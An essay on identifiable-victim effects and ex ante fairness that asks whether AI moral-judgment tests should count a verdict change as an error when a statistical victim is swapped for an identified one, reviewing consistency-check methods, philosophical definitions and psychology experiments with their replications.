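# Should an AI's verdict change when a statistical victim becomes an identified one? Bias, ex ante fairness and how to score the test

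## Named people, statistical lives and what a swapped test item changes

The identifiable victim effect is the reported tendency to help an identified person more than unidentified victims in the same need. In this literature, an identified person is someone picked out as the one who will suffer a harm or escape it, while a statistical life is a death expected in a group when nobody knows which member will die. Scholars disagree about whether the tendency is a mistake or a response to something that matters morally. Some researchers test the moral judgment of large language models (the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) by giving a model the same case twice with one feature changed, and they count a change of verdict as an error. If the changed feature is whether the victim is identified, scoring the test this way assumes that identification doesn't matter morally, which is the point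 in dispute.

A test item might describe a mine accident that has trapped one miner in one gallery and two in another. The rescue team can reach only one gallery before the air runs out, and the model must choose which. Suppose it chooses the two. The tester then keeps the single trapped miner but replaces the other two with a safety programme. The money for the rescue could instead pay for roof supports that would remove a 0.2% risk of death over the coming year for each of 1,000 workers. That would prevent two expected deaths, so the count is still one against two. If the model now chooses the trapped miner, has it made an error?

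The additive view holds that we should minimise expected harm summed over people, whoever bears it. On this view the verdict should be the same in both versions, because two is more than one in each. Other moral theories imply a different answer, and the test item looks less simple once we list everything the tester changed.

### Why testers compare pairs of cases

Testers work with pairs because nobody has an agreed answer key for moral dilemmas. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, worked out the logic for a neighbouring problem, how to find mistakes in a system that outperforms the people judging it. A consistency rule in their sense has two parts. If some inputs x₁, x₂, … stand in a relation P, then the correct answers to them must stand in a relation Q. A model f is consistent with the rule if

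P(x₁, x₂, …) ⇒ Q(f(x₁), f(x₂), …)

for all inputs. Where the inputs satisfy P and the model's outputs violate Q, at least one output is wrong, although the tester cannot tell which. Invariance is the simplest such rule: inputs that are the same in every way that matters should get the same output.

Chess gives a clear example, because rotating or mirroring a position without pawns or castling changes nothing about the game. Fluri and colleagues did this to positions evaluated by Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine that plays far above human level. For some positions, the engine's estimated chance of winning changed by up to 69%. At least one of two estimates that far apart must be badly wrong, even if no human knows the position's true value. The team also asked GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model of the time, to decide on bail for 1,560 suspects. In 78 cases, the model denied a suspect bail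 but granted it when the same suspect was given a worse criminal record.

These results depend on the rule being true. The rules of chess guarantee that a rotated board is the same game, and few people would argue that an extra felony strengthens the case for release. Fluri and colleagues therefore kept mainly to rules that always hold, accepting that they would find fewer mistakes so that they could be confident each one was real. They also acknowledge that some of their paraphrased questions might plausibly describe different events, in which case different answers would not be inconsistent.

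A further difficulty in applying the method to ethics is that Fluri and colleagues assume a correct answer exists even if nobody knows it, and some people deny this for moral dilemmas. Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, try to avoid the assumption by asking only whether a model follows a coherent policy, meaning that its verdicts stay the same when the morally relevant features do and respond when those features change. They paraphrased three workplace dilemmas five ways each, raised the stakes in five steps, and tested nine leading models on the combinations. With the stakes held fixed, rewording alone changed the share of runs with a given verdict by up to 99 percentage points. This test is fair under any moral theory when the changes are to punctuation, wording or the name of a software tool.

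Libert and colleagues tie relevance to the "target", their word for whatever values or principles the system is supposed to follow, so a feature that is irrelevant to one target may be decisive for another. In the mine case, whether a danger falls on one man or is shared among a thousand is irrelevant if the target is to minimise expected deaths, but relevant if the target is to be able to justify the choice to each person affected. The test therefore cannot be neutral between moral theories when they disagree about whether the swapped feature matters.

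Kilov, Guyot and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, state that a change to a test case must preserve its morally relevant structure, because otherwise a shift in the response may reflect a real difference between the cases. They inserted unrelated stories, irrelevant details or old chat logs into 1,000 short moral cases, then compared the lists of morally relevant features that eight models produced with and without these additions. Two experts reviewed a sample of 30 cases with added details and agreed almost completely that the details were irrelevant. The lists stayed similar in content across all the changes. Kilov and colleagues add that such stability is necessary for moral sensitivity but not sufficient, since a model that gave the same stock answer to every case would also be perfectly stable.

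An invariance test expects the same verdict on both items of a matched pair. It assumes that the items differ in only one feature and that this feature is morally irrelevant. Kilov and colleagues' experts agreed that a stray detail was irrelevant, but nobody could get two moral philosophers of different schools to agree on that for a swap between a trapped miner and a thousand workers at slight risk.

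Even where both assumptions hold, a single flip on the mine item could be chance. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026), which covers 129,156 judgments by four models, found that verdicts changed in 4–13% of reruns with no edits. Surface edits flipped 7.5% of verdicts, and retelling a case from another point of view flipped 24.3%.

Consistency still matters. *Incoherent by Design?* (2026) cites an experiment in which ChatGPT gave contradictory advice on trolley-type dilemmas, and the advice shifted users' moral judgments more than they realised. If a model's verdict on a rescue depends on a turn of phrase, people will treat that accident of wording as a moral reason.

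### Schelling's distinction

The American economist Thomas Schelling distinguished an individual life from a statistical one in *The life you save may be your own* (1968), an essay for a Brookings Institution volume on public spending. In his best-known illustration, a six-year-old girl needs an operation to live until Christmas, and strangers flood the post office with small change to help her. But when people hear that without a sales tax Massachusetts hospitals will decline and "cause a barely perceptible increase in preventable deaths", few weep or write a cheque.

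Schelling used the contrast in public sympathy to introduce his main subject, which was how governments should value safety. Banzhaf (2013), in *The Cold-War Origins of the Value of Statistical Life (VSL)*, traces the problem to the RAND Corporation, a think tank that advised the US Air Force. In 1950 RAND infuriated the Air Force by recommending a bombing plan that relied on cheap, vulnerable propeller planes and gave the crews' lives a weight of zero. Economists then looked for a figure to replace the zero. Jack Carlson, a former fighter pilot who wrote his dissertation under Schelling, used the cost of an ejection capsule to calculate the minimum value the Air Force must place on a pilot's life. His minimum ranged from $1.17 million to $9 million, depending on his assumptions about costs and lives saved. Carlson also examined the extra pay that individuals accept for dangerous work, but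 he left it as the price of a small risk and did not convert it into a price per life.

Schelling joined the two perspectives. He set aside the worth of any particular, known person and asked what lowering the frequency of death is worth, and to whom. He answered that it is worth something to the people who may die, each of whom is buying a slightly better chance of survival. Banzhaf gives an example with the same total as the mine item. Cleaner air in a city of one million people lowers each resident's risk of early death by one in 500,000, or 0.0002 percentage points, which saves two lives in expectation across the city.

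A test item has to describe the same benefit either as "two statistical lives" or as "a 0.2% lower risk for each of 1,000 workers", and both descriptions are correct. Readers may picture two people when they see the first, but may think nobody in particular has much at stake when they see the second. Banzhaf reports a related complaint from another economist, Trudy Ann Cameron, that the phrase "value of a statistical life" misleads the public, who hear "lives" where economists mean risks.

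Expected deaths are an average over possible outcomes. If the 1,000 risks in the mine are independent, then without the roof supports there is about a 13.5% chance that nobody would die and about a 27% chance that exactly two people would. In the first version, the two trapped miners were sure to die without help. The second version replaces those two certain deaths with an uncertain number that averages two.

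One can judge such a gamble *ex ante*, by people's prospects before the outcome is known, or *ex post*, by what actually happens to them. Ex ante, every worker in the mine has a 99.8% chance of surviving the year. Ex post, there will probably be one or more dead workers, with names and families, whom the supports would have saved.

The additive view gives the same total from either standpoint, but contractualism can give different verdicts. Contractualism, most associated with the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, holds that an act is right if it is allowed by principles no individual could reasonably reject. It compares people's complaints one by one and never adds them together, so a thousand small complaints cannot outweigh one large one. The verdict therefore depends on how we measure a worker's complaint against a decision to rescue the trapped miner. An ex ante complaint is based on her prospects,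 so a 0.2% risk makes it weak. An ex post complaint belongs to whoever ends up dead, and it is as strong as the miner's because it counts the full harm of death. Żuradzki (2018), in *The normative significance of identifiability*, notes that Scanlon is usually read as holding the ex post version and that several later writers have preferred the ex ante one. An ex ante contractualist can consistently favour the trapped miner over the safety programme, since no single worker has a complaint as strong as his.

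### Four meanings of "identified"

The trapped miner differs from the thousand workers in several ways at once, and writers who call him "identified" do not always mean the same one. The four meanings to distinguish are description, settled identity, concentrated risk and number.

**Description** means telling the reader a victim's name, age, face or story without changing anyone's risk. For example, Maria Keller, a 41-year-old electrician at the mine with two children, has a 3% chance of dying in the coming year from a fault that may or may not develop. The reader knows a good deal about her, but whether she will be a victim is not yet determined. Charities use this kind of identification in their appeals, and many of the donation experiments vary it.

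**Settled identity** means that it is already fixed who the victim is, whether or not anyone knows. Suppose that two of the 1,000 workers have unknowingly breathed in a lethal dose of gas and will die without treatment, and that a laboratory has their names in a sealed envelope. The mine's managers know only that there are two victims among the 1,000, and have no name, face or story for either. On their evidence, each worker faces a risk of 0.2%, the same as in the case of the roof supports.

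**Concentrated risk** is a high probability of harm to one or a few people, as opposed to spread risk. Suppose rescuers hear a man knocking behind a rockfall. They do not know his name or age, but they know that he is certain to die unless they dig. The risk is concentrated on him, and it is also settled who the victim is, because a particular man is knocking. To separate these two features, the danger has to lie in the future. For example, a lone watchman must cross a gangway tonight, and the gangway has a nine in ten chance of giving way. The risk is concentrated on him, but whether he will be a victim is still open.

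The sealed envelope case shows that "risk" is ambiguous. On the managers' evidence, the danger is spread evenly over the workforce. In another sense it is fully concentrated, because two people are doomed and the other 998 are safe. Stefánsson's *Identified Person "Bias" as Decreasing Marginal Value of Chances* discusses the same problem using a kidney allotted to one of two patients by a coin toss that has already happened but whose result nobody has seen. Each patient has a half chance on the evidence, but their objective chances are unequal. Stefánsson doubts that a merely evidential chance can be good for the person who has it. If new data show that Daphne's prospects of survival are better than her doctors believed, she will welcome the news, but her situation was that good all along. Objective chances are also problematic, because if the world is deterministic, then on some accounts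 every objective chance is zero or one, and no risk is ever spread. In test items, "risk" nearly always means risk on the available evidence, but the item writers seldom say so.

**Number** refers to whether there is one victim or many. Eight children in a clinic could each have a name and a photograph, and each be certain to die without a drug. They would have everything that makes the trapped miner vivid and more, except that there would be no single child to focus on. Some experimenters have reported a singularity effect, in which identification raises help for one victim but not for a group. If they are right, being "identified" in the psychological sense partly means being the only victim. The number of victims is also distinct from the number of people exposed to the risk. The roof supports, for example, would protect 1,000 people in order to prevent about two deaths.

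| Case | Description | Settled identity | Concentrated risk (on the evidence) | One person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maria Keller, 3% risk | yes | no | no | yes |
| Two names in a sealed envelope | no | yes | no | no |
| Unnamed man behind the rockfall | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Watchman on the gangway | no | no | yes | yes |
| Eight named children | yes | yes | yes | no |

### Two definitions from the literature

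Stefánsson takes his definition of the bias from the volume that Cohen, Daniels and Eyal published in 2015. They describe it as a greater inclination to assist, and to avoid harming, "persons and groups identified as those at high risk of great harm" than others who will suffer or already suffer similar harm and are not yet identified. Under this definition, people in the table's cases count as identified when the risk is concentrated on them and somebody knows it. The man behind the rockfall counts as identified although nobody knows his name. Maria Keller does not, unless 3% is a high risk. The two workers in the envelope count as unidentified, because the definition expressly treats people who already suffer the harm unnoticed that way. The eight children count as identified, since the definition covers groups as well as individuals, so the number of people makes no difference. Stefánsson's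 own reading is narrower. He uses "identified" to mean "already at high risk" and "statistical" to mean "not yet at high risk", so his distinction depends only on how concentrated the risk is.

Żuradzki instead classifies potential victims by who can know their identity and when. In his example, five women are in danger. If nobody acts, Alice and one of the other four will die, and the decision-maker can save only one of these two. Alice is identified ex ante because the decision-maker can pick her out before choosing. The other potential victim is unidentified ex ante, and Żuradzki divides such people into three types. An *ex post identifiable* person is one whom the decision-maker can pick out afterwards. An *unidentifiable* person is a definite individual whom nobody will ever be able to name, because of limits in knowledge or technology. With a *statistical* individual, in his strict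 sense, there is no fact about who the person is. He suggests that after a mass vaccination, for example, it may not be true of any particular person that she would have died without it.

In the mine case, his scheme oddly puts the same thousand workers into different classes depending on which option the model chooses. If the model chooses the trapped miner and two workers die during the year, their colleagues will know who they were, so the victims are identifiable ex post. If it chooses the roof supports, nobody will ever learn whom the supports saved, and perhaps there is no answer. Other preventive measures regularly have the same result, because people can identify those harmed without them but not those they protect.

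Żuradzki's levels distinguish more finely whether a victim's identity is settled and what people know about it. They don't separate out how victims are described, how many there are or how concentrated the risk is. In his example, the risk is more concentrated on Alice, who faces certain death, while each of the other four has a one in four chance of dying if nobody acts. A reader who feels that Alice should come first may be moved by the rescuer's knowledge of who she is or by the size of her risk. Żuradzki adds that none of the experiments he knew of had separated unidentifiable victims from strictly statistical ones, so he had no evidence on whether people treat them differently.

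### What a name swap changes

A tester might turn "One of the 1,000 workers will die this year unless the company acts" into an identified version by writing "Tom Reyes, one of the 1,000 workers, will die this year unless the company acts." Both versions involve one death, but the second adds a name and also changes the distribution of risk. Tom's risk rises from 0.1% to 100%, and everyone else's falls to zero. The victim's identity, which the first sentence left open, is now settled and known to the decision-maker. If a model recommends action only in the second case, the tester can't tell whether it is responding to the name, which hardly anyone would defend, or to the concentration of risk, which ex ante contractualists do defend.

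A different edit changes only the description. In both versions, a miner is trapped behind the rock and certain to die without rescue, but only one version names him as Tom Reyes. The name changes neither anyone's risk nor how settled the victim's identity is. The additive view and both forms of contractualism require the same verdict on both versions, so an invariance test is justified here. It is also justified when the edit names Tom Reyes as one of 1,000 workers who each have a 0.2% risk.

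Identifying a victim can also add information about them. A name often suggests a sex or a nationality, and an age indicates roughly how many years of life are at stake. People disagree about whether the number of years matters. Banzhaf recalls that in 2003 the US Environmental Protection Agency set a lower value on the statistical lives of elderly citizens, reasoning that they had fewer years left, and backed down after an outcry that reached Congress. A tester who changes "a miner" to "Tom Reyes, 24" has therefore added an age, which some people think is relevant to whom one should save.

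The mine item from the beginning contains no names, and description is the only kind of identification that the tester kept the same in both versions. The versions differ in whether the victims' identities are settled, how concentrated the risk is, how many people are exposed, and whether the deaths are certain or only expected. One version also offers a rescue today, while the other offers protection over the coming year.

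## What experiments on people have found

In 1987, strangers sent more than $700,000 to the family of Jessica McClure, an 18-month-old girl who spent 58 hours trapped in a well in Texas. Jenni and Loewenstein (1997) remark in *Explaining the "Identifiable Victim Effect"* that similar sums spent on preventive health care for children could save hundreds of lives, yet money for such care is hard to raise. The comparison has the same flaw as the mine item, because any of several facts could explain the donations: the public knew Jessica's name and face, she was already in danger, she would die without a rescue, and she was one child.

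### Testing the causes one at a time

Jenni and Loewenstein listed four candidate causes and wrote a pair of scenarios for each. The first is vividness, meaning that people hear more about identified victims. The second is certainty, since an identified victim will die unless someone acts, whereas statistical deaths are only expected. Third, people may respond to the share of a "reference group" that a rescue would save. If 120 people die in plane crashes in a year, they are 120 of the millions who fly, but if one crash kills all 120 people aboard a plane, they are 120 out of 120. The fourth is timing. They call a decision ex post if it comes after the event that endangers the victim and ex ante if it comes before. They use these terms only for when people act, not for how strong a victim's complaint is.

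In their first study, 86 people rated from one to five how important it was for the government to remove each danger. The questionnaire kept the two scenarios in each pair apart. Another 41 people saw each pair side by side and chose the more important scenario, with "equally important" as an option. Most participants were students in Pittsburgh, and the rest included 30 visitors to a shopping mall near Boston. The table shows how many people favoured each scenario.

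| Scenarios compared | Separate ratings: first higher / second higher / equal | Side by side: first / second / equal |
|---|---|---|
| Described victim or anonymous victim | 8 / 13 / 64 | 4 / 1 / 35 |
| Ten certain deaths or ten expected deaths | 26 / 6 / 54 | 11 / 8 / 19 |
| Saving 25 of 25 or 25 of 50,000 | 44 / 13 / 29 | 21 / 3 / 17 |
| Acting after exposure or before it | 12 / 24 / 50 | 7 / 9 / 25 |

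For three of the four pairs, the most common answer was that the two scenarios mattered equally. The exception was the pair that varied the size of the reference group. About half of the participants thought it more important to save 25 people out of 25 than 25 out of 50,000, even when they saw the two cases together, which suggests that they endorsed the distinction on reflection.

Certainty made a difference only in the separate ratings. In the two scenarios testing certainty, a food company has sold yoghurt to about 1,000 people. In one, ten pots are contaminated and exactly ten buyers will die unless the company finds and treats them. In the other, about 1% of people have an unrecognised allergy to an ingredient, so ten deaths are expected but there may be more or fewer. On the evidence, each buyer faces the same 1% risk in both. Jenni and Loewenstein suspect that blame influenced the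 ratings, because a company is more obviously at fault for contamination than for an allergy.

They repeated the exercise with 121 adults at Pittsburgh airport, each of whom saw only one version of each scenario. To test whether describing the victim mattered, they wrote a news story about a driver trapped in a collapsed car park after an earthquake. Some participants learned only the victim's sex, others also read about the victim's age, job and family, and a third group got those details and a photograph. All of them then rated how strongly they would support closing a nearby freeway, which carried 230,000 cars a day, to make the rescue slightly safer. Neither the details nor the photograph significantly increased support.

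The reference group again seemed to matter. Jenni and Loewenstein described a project to protect pedestrians at one Pittsburgh intersection, which would save two lives a year. They presented these as two of the four people who died at the intersection, two of the 112 who died on roads in the region, or two of the 1,700 who died on roads in the state. The project's average priority fell from 0.66 to 0.19 to −0.25 as the group grew, where zero is a participant's own average rating across the questions. The difference fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p < 0.06).

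From these results, Jenni and Loewenstein suggest that the whole identifiable victim effect may come from the size of the reference group, because an identified victim is one out of one. They connect this to concentrated risk, but their scenarios did not vary how concentrated the risk was. The denominators in the intersection scenario are numbers of deaths, not numbers of people exposed to danger. The same pedestrians cross the same road in all three versions, with the same risk of dying. The participants therefore responded to how the questionnaire framed the two deaths.

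Another pair of scenarios differed in almost every respect. Participants imagined running a hospital and refusing either an experimental treatment with a 0.1% chance of saving a child with acute lead poisoning, or a screening programme where there was a 0.1% chance that any local child would be exposed to fatal levels of lead. In both scenarios, a child then died. Participants felt 0.8 points more responsible, on a seven-point scale, for the child in the hospital. The pair reproduces the contrast in public sympathy that Schelling described, but we cannot tell which of the differences produced the gap.

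### Settled beneficiaries without names

Jenni and Loewenstein were surprised to find no effect from describing the victim. Small and Loewenstein (2003) followed up in *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim*, looking for a way to identify a victim without telling donors anything about that person. They reasoned that even a name could bias the test, because people might feel special sympathy for someone with that kind of name.

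In Small and Loewenstein's laboratory experiment, students at Carnegie Mellon University each received $10 in tokens, and then half of them drew a card that made them lose it all. Each student who kept the money could share it with one who had lost it, known only by a number. Some givers drew this number just before deciding how much to share, and the others just after. Those who drew it before deciding gave $3.42 on average, compared with $2.12 for the others, and 46% of them gave at least half of their money, compared with 19%. Similar shares of both groups gave nothing. They report p = 0.02, but the result is less secure than this suggests because they assigned students to conditions in whole groups of ten and then analysed the 76 allocations as if they were independent.

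They then tried the same idea with a real charity, Habitat for Humanity, which builds homes for poor families. They paid 234 people in Pittsburgh $5 for an unrelated survey and gave them a letter asking for a donation. The letter described four families on the waiting list and said either that the charity had already decided which of them would get the next house or that it would decide later. It never revealed the choice. People gave $2.93 on average when the charity had already chosen and $2.33 when it had not. In the first case 69.5% of people gave something, compared with 56.9% in the second (p = 0.05 for both differences).

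The letter about a future choice might have made the charity seem less organised to donors. To check, Small and Loewenstein showed the letters to another 42 students, who trusted the charity equally in both versions and expected the chosen family to be equally needy. They also reported similar sympathy and feelings of responsibility. Small and Loewenstein favour an emotional explanation of the effect but acknowledge that their experiments provide no direct evidence for one.

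These experiments kept the description, the number of people helped and the risk given what the donor knew the same. They varied only whether it was already settled who would receive the donor's help. In both conditions it was already settled who the victims were, since the losing students had lost their money and all four families needed a home. The results therefore do not show how people treat someone who is not yet a victim, such as a miner whom a weak roof might kill next year.

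### One girl and a famine

The best-known experiments compare a single child with statistics about millions. In *Sympathy and callousness*, Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2007) paid 121 people at a university in Pennsylvania $5 for an unrelated survey, then invited them to donate to Save the Children. Half read about a girl named Rokia and saw her picture. The others read facts about food shortages, such as that three million people in Zambia faced hunger. Everyone was told that the money would go towards the same food crisis in southern Africa and Ethiopia. People gave $2.83 on average after reading about Rokia, and $1.17 after reading the statistics.

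Small and colleagues tested whether people would correct the difference if they knew about it. Some participants first read a short account of research showing that people react more strongly to specific individuals than to statistics, with Baby Jessica as the example. The gap narrowed because donations to Rokia fell to $1.36, while donations in response to the statistics hardly moved, at $1.26.

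Participants might have taken the lesson as a hint to give less to individuals. To test this, Small and colleagues ran a follow-up with 99 people, telling some that people react more strongly to individuals and others that people react less strongly to statistics. The wording made no significant difference, and average donations stayed between $1.00 and $1.43 in all four groups. In another experiment, 159 people saw Rokia's story, the statistics or both. Average donations were $2.38 for the story, $1.14 for the statistics and $1.43 for both, so adding the statistics to the story reduced donations almost to the level for statistics alone.

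One explanation is that the statistics made any donation seem negligible compared with the need. Small and colleagues tested another explanation, that deliberate thinking suppresses sympathy, by asking 165 people either to do arithmetic or to describe their feelings about words such as "baby" before they saw an appeal. People gave Rokia an average of $1.19 after doing arithmetic and $2.34 after describing their feelings. For the statistical appeal, the averages were $1.54 and $1.45. The pattern fits an emotional account, although in the first experiment people who read about Rokia did not report significantly stronger feelings than people who read the statistics.

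Rokia's appeal differs from the famine appeal both in how it describes the victims and in how many it describes. Many of the people in the statistics were already hungry, so they were not statistical lives in the strict sense. Neither appeal gave anyone's chance of dying. These experiments show that a charity may raise more with a photograph of one child than with figures about millions, but they do not show whether the photograph or the focus on a single child made the difference.

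### One child or eight

In *The "Identified Victim" Effect*, Kogut and Ritov (2005) separated these two features. They told 247 students at the Hebrew University in Jerusalem about either one sick child or eight, whose lives depended on an expensive new drug. The cost was 1.5 million shekels (about $300,000) in every version, and the drug would go to all the children or to none. Some students read nothing more about the children, while others learned their ages, their ages and names, or their ages and names with a picture. The students then said how much they would give. The table shows the average amounts in shekels.

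| Information given | One child | Eight children |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47 | 44 |
| Age | 26 | 47 |
| Age and name | 73 | 45 |
| Age, name and picture | 84 | 43 |

A fully identified child attracted larger contributions than an unidentified one, but identifying eight children made no significant difference, a pattern called the singularity effect. Giving a single child's name and age without a picture did not produce a statistically reliable increase. Individual answers varied widely, and the lower figure for a child identified only by age is hard to explain except as chance.

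A second experiment with 112 students produced a similar pattern. Students who saw one identified child also reported more distress, an average of 5.3 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.0 for one unidentified child and 4.4 for a group of eight, whether identified or not. When Kogut and Ritov gave 78 students 10 shekels each and invited real donations, the students gave an average of 6.37 shekels for one identified child and 3.22 for eight identified children. This experiment had no unidentified victims, so it tested only the effect of the number of victims.

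Whether people consider the two cases separately or together may also matter. In *The singularity effect of identified victims in separate and joint evaluations*, Kogut and Ritov (2005) found that the single child received more than the group when different people judged each case. Small and colleagues report that people who could give to either or both gave similar amounts to each, and less overall. Culture may matter too. In *Scope insensitivity in helping decisions*, Kogut, Slovic and Västfjäll (2015) found that people from collectivist cultures, which emphasise ties between people, were more likely to give similar amounts to one child and to eight.

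Doctors have shown a related pattern in decisions that involve no donation. Kogut and Ritov describe a study in which the physician Donald Redelmeier and the psychologist Amos Tversky asked doctors to consider either one patient or a group of similar patients. Doctors were more likely to order an extra test and to recommend a risky therapy when they considered one patient. The study again varied the number of people, and it concerns medical judgment more than a choice about whom to save.

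### Larger samples and smaller effects

Most of these experiments had only a few dozen people in each condition, and several of their p-values are close to 0.05. Effects like these often shrink when researchers repeat the experiments with more people.

A 2016 meta-analysis pooled 41 comparisons from 13 articles and found an average correlation of r = 0.05 between identifying a victim and helping (95% confidence interval 0.003 to 0.10). Squaring that correlation shows that identification would explain about a quarter of one per cent of the variation in how much people helped. Of the study features examined, only the number of identified victims reliably changed the result. The correlation was 0.10 for a single victim and −0.09 for a group, with the group's interval just reaching zero.

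Some of the pooled comparisons came from conditions meant to remove the effect, such as the lesson about Baby Jessica, so the average may be a little too low. The average also covers only identification through personal details such as a name or picture, often combined with a difference in the number of victims. The pool left out the experiments by Small and Loewenstein and by Jenni and Loewenstein, so it provides no estimate for settled beneficiaries or reference groups.

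A bigger concern is that journals may have published the positive results and not the others. The 2016 analysis found no serious sign of this. But Maier, Wong and Feldman (2024), in *Revisiting and Rethinking the Identifiable Victim Effect*, reanalysed the same data with newer methods and found moderate evidence of publication bias. They estimated the average correlation at 0.002. By their calculation, the data were about 15 times more likely if there was no effect than if there was one.

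Maier and colleagues also repeated the comparison between an individual child and famine statistics, after registering their plan in advance. They measured the effect by partial eta squared, the share of variation that a factor explains once the other factors in the experiment are set aside. The value for identification was 0.06 in Small and colleagues' first experiment but 0.000 in the replication, where the 95% confidence interval reached only 0.003. The main difference from the original is that participants in the replication said what they would give but did not hand over any money.

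*Revisiting the impact of singularity on the Identified Victim Effect* (Majumder, Tai and colleagues, 2024) repeated Kogut and Ritov's 112-person experiment with 2,003 Americans recruited online, 1,835 of whom remained after planned exclusions. Participants offered no more for a single identified child than for a single unidentified one. The original experiment had found that the effect of identification differed between one victim and eight (partial eta squared 0.062), but the replication found no such difference (0.00). Its sample was large enough to detect an effect about a sixth of the original size. Ratings of distress did not follow the original pattern either.

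Donations in this replication were hypothetical and capped at $5, and in one condition about 36% of people chose the maximum, so some real differences may not have shown. Majumder and colleagues also slightly distorted the photographs to protect the children's identities. This matters because in Kogut and Ritov's first experiment identification had a reliable effect only when it included a picture. A replication with clear photographs and real money could still find an effect. However, Majumder and colleagues note that the three most powerful studies in the 2016 pool all found effects close to zero, including one with 12,802 participants.

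In the replication, participants offered less for children presented as Russian than for children presented as American, although this difference was also small.

The evidence on the number of victims is more mixed. *Helping one or helping many?*, a meta-analysis of 95 samples totalling 13,259 people, found that people tend to help less as the group of victims grows. Majumder and colleagues found no such decline, but their participants also did not offer significantly more for eight children than for one. Kogut and Ritov's first experiment had the same result on average. People's failure to give more when there are more victims looks more robust than any tendency to give more to a named individual.

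The best estimate is therefore that description alone has close to zero effect on giving. There may be a small effect when the victim is a single child shown in a photograph and the donations are real. Small and Loewenstein's finding about beneficiaries who have already been chosen rests on two modest experiments, and the large replications did not test it.

### Who varied the risk?

In the mine case, an ex ante contractualist favours the trapped miner because the danger is concentrated on him. None of the main experiments isolates the concentration of danger. The table lists how the versions in each experiment differed.

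| Experiment | Description | Settled identity | Concentrated risk (on the evidence) | Number of victims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jenni and Loewenstein, trapped driver | varied | same | same | same |
| Jenni and Loewenstein, intersection | same | same | same | same |
| Jenni and Loewenstein, lead poisoning | varied | varied | varied | same |
| Small and Loewenstein | same | varied for the beneficiary only | same | same |
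| Small and colleagues | varied | same | not stated | varied |
| Kogut and Ritov | varied | same | same | varied |

Jenni and Loewenstein cite two findings from other researchers that come closer. Ilana Ritov and Jonathan Baron found that people tolerated a vaccine's risks less when the side effects threatened only a small susceptible group, even though nobody could tell in advance who belonged to it. This resembles the two names in the sealed envelope, because only a few people are actually in danger but, on the evidence available, everyone's risk is the same. Economists have also found that people will pay more than ten times as much to avoid a 10% chance of their own death as to avoid a 1% chance. A concentrated risk therefore matters disproportionately to the person who bears it, but this finding doesn't show whether a stranger choosing whom to protect would give it the same extra weight.

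A direct test would keep the expected deaths, the description and the timing the same. For example, a mine's managers might have time tonight either to repair the gangway that the watchman must cross, removing his 90% risk of death, or to clear a gas leak that exposes each of 900 workers to a 0.1% risk of death. Either choice would prevent 0.9 expected deaths. The number of people exposed has to differ, because spreading a risk means exposing more people to it. The failed replications varied names, photographs and group sizes, so we cannot infer from them which option people would choose.

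## What would make the effect a bias

Suppose most people would repair the watchman's gangway and leave the gas leak, even though either choice prevents 0.9 expected deaths. To call that preference a bias, we need a norm it violates. We can't get that norm from experiments, because they only record what people choose.

The norm might be a moral theory, such as the additive view. On that view, anyone who gives the watchman priority is mistaken, including someone who has thought about the additive view and rejected it. Or the norm might be the person's own considered standards, meaning what she would judge given the facts and time to think. In that case the same preference may be an error in one person and not in another. Żuradzki remarks that people who favour identified victims are less likely to achieve the goals they value most, such as saving as many lives as possible. That is a fair criticism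 of someone who has this goal, but not of an ex ante contractualist, who does not have it.

The word "bias" therefore settles little. Stefánsson uses it for a preference that he defends, and asks readers not to take it as pejorative.

### From equal worth to equal treatment

Żuradzki quotes the philosophers Dan Brock and Daniel Wikler, who wrote that statistical lives saved are "just as real as identified lives saved" and have the same worth. The full argument runs as follows:

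1. Every person's life has the same worth.
2. A death is therefore equally bad whoever dies, and whether or not anyone knows beforehand who it will be.
3. We may add together different people's claims to protection, counting a 0.2% risk of death as 0.2% of a death.
4. We should satisfy the larger total, and treat equal totals alike.
5. Equal numbers of expected deaths therefore call for equal treatment.

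Lisa Heinzerling's *The Rights of Statistical People* (2000) rejects the idea that a statistical life is only a bundle of small risks. If the mine's roof stays unsupported and a worker dies, that worker loses her whole life, not 0.2% of it. This is a reply to anyone who resists the second step by saying that nobody's life is really at stake.

The third step is the controversial one, and it does not follow from the first two. Equal worth does not determine how to combine people's claims. Similarly, majority rule and a unanimity rule both give every voter equal standing but can produce opposite results. Contractualists accept that lives have equal worth but compare complaints one at a time. The philosopher John Taurek went further in 1977 and denied that we must save five strangers rather than one simply because there are more of them. He would toss a coin, which gives each of the six an equal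 chance. According to *Don't Count on Taurek*, Rob Lawlor defends the intermediate view that numbers may matter in a choice between one person and a million without mattering in a choice between one and five.

In *Risking Life and Limb*, Michael Otsuka argues against the view that spreading a risk weakens the complaints against it. He accepts that we should discount a complaint when the harm is improbable, but thinks we should discount it by the chance that *someone* will suffer the harm, not by each person's chance. Suppose the laboratory's sealed envelope contains one name, and that worker will certainly die without treatment. Each of the 1,000 workers has a 0.1% risk on the managers' evidence, but the chance that someone will die without treatment is 100%. On Otsuka's principle, the complaint against doing nothing therefore has its full strength before anyone opens the envelope.

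Otsuka extends the principle to objectively open risks, where it is not yet fixed who will be harmed, and even to cases where there is no fact about who the victim would have been. He holds that when the number of victims is also unknown, we still have reason to prevent the greatest expected harm and not to prefer identified victims.

Applying this to the roof supports shows how much depends on adding claims together. If the workers' 0.2% risks are independent, the chance that at least one of them will die is about 86.5%. A single complaint discounted by that figure is nearly as strong as the trapped miner's, but still weaker. To favour the roof supports, we must also count the 59% chance that at least two workers will die, the 32% chance that at least three will, and so on. If N is the number of deaths, these chances add up to the expected number:

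P(N ≥ 1) + P(N ≥ 2) + P(N ≥ 3) + … = 2

Otsuka's discount removes most of the miner's advantage, but the workers' case becomes stronger than the miner's only when we add the further possible deaths. *Don't Count on Taurek* discusses a separate defense of counting people, which Otsuka published in 2004 as an argument against "numbers skepticism", the view that we have no duty to save the greater number from equally serious harm. His opponents may also object to the discount itself, on the grounds that a complaint has to belong to a person and "someone" is not a further person alongside the 1,000 workers, each of whom faces only a small risk.

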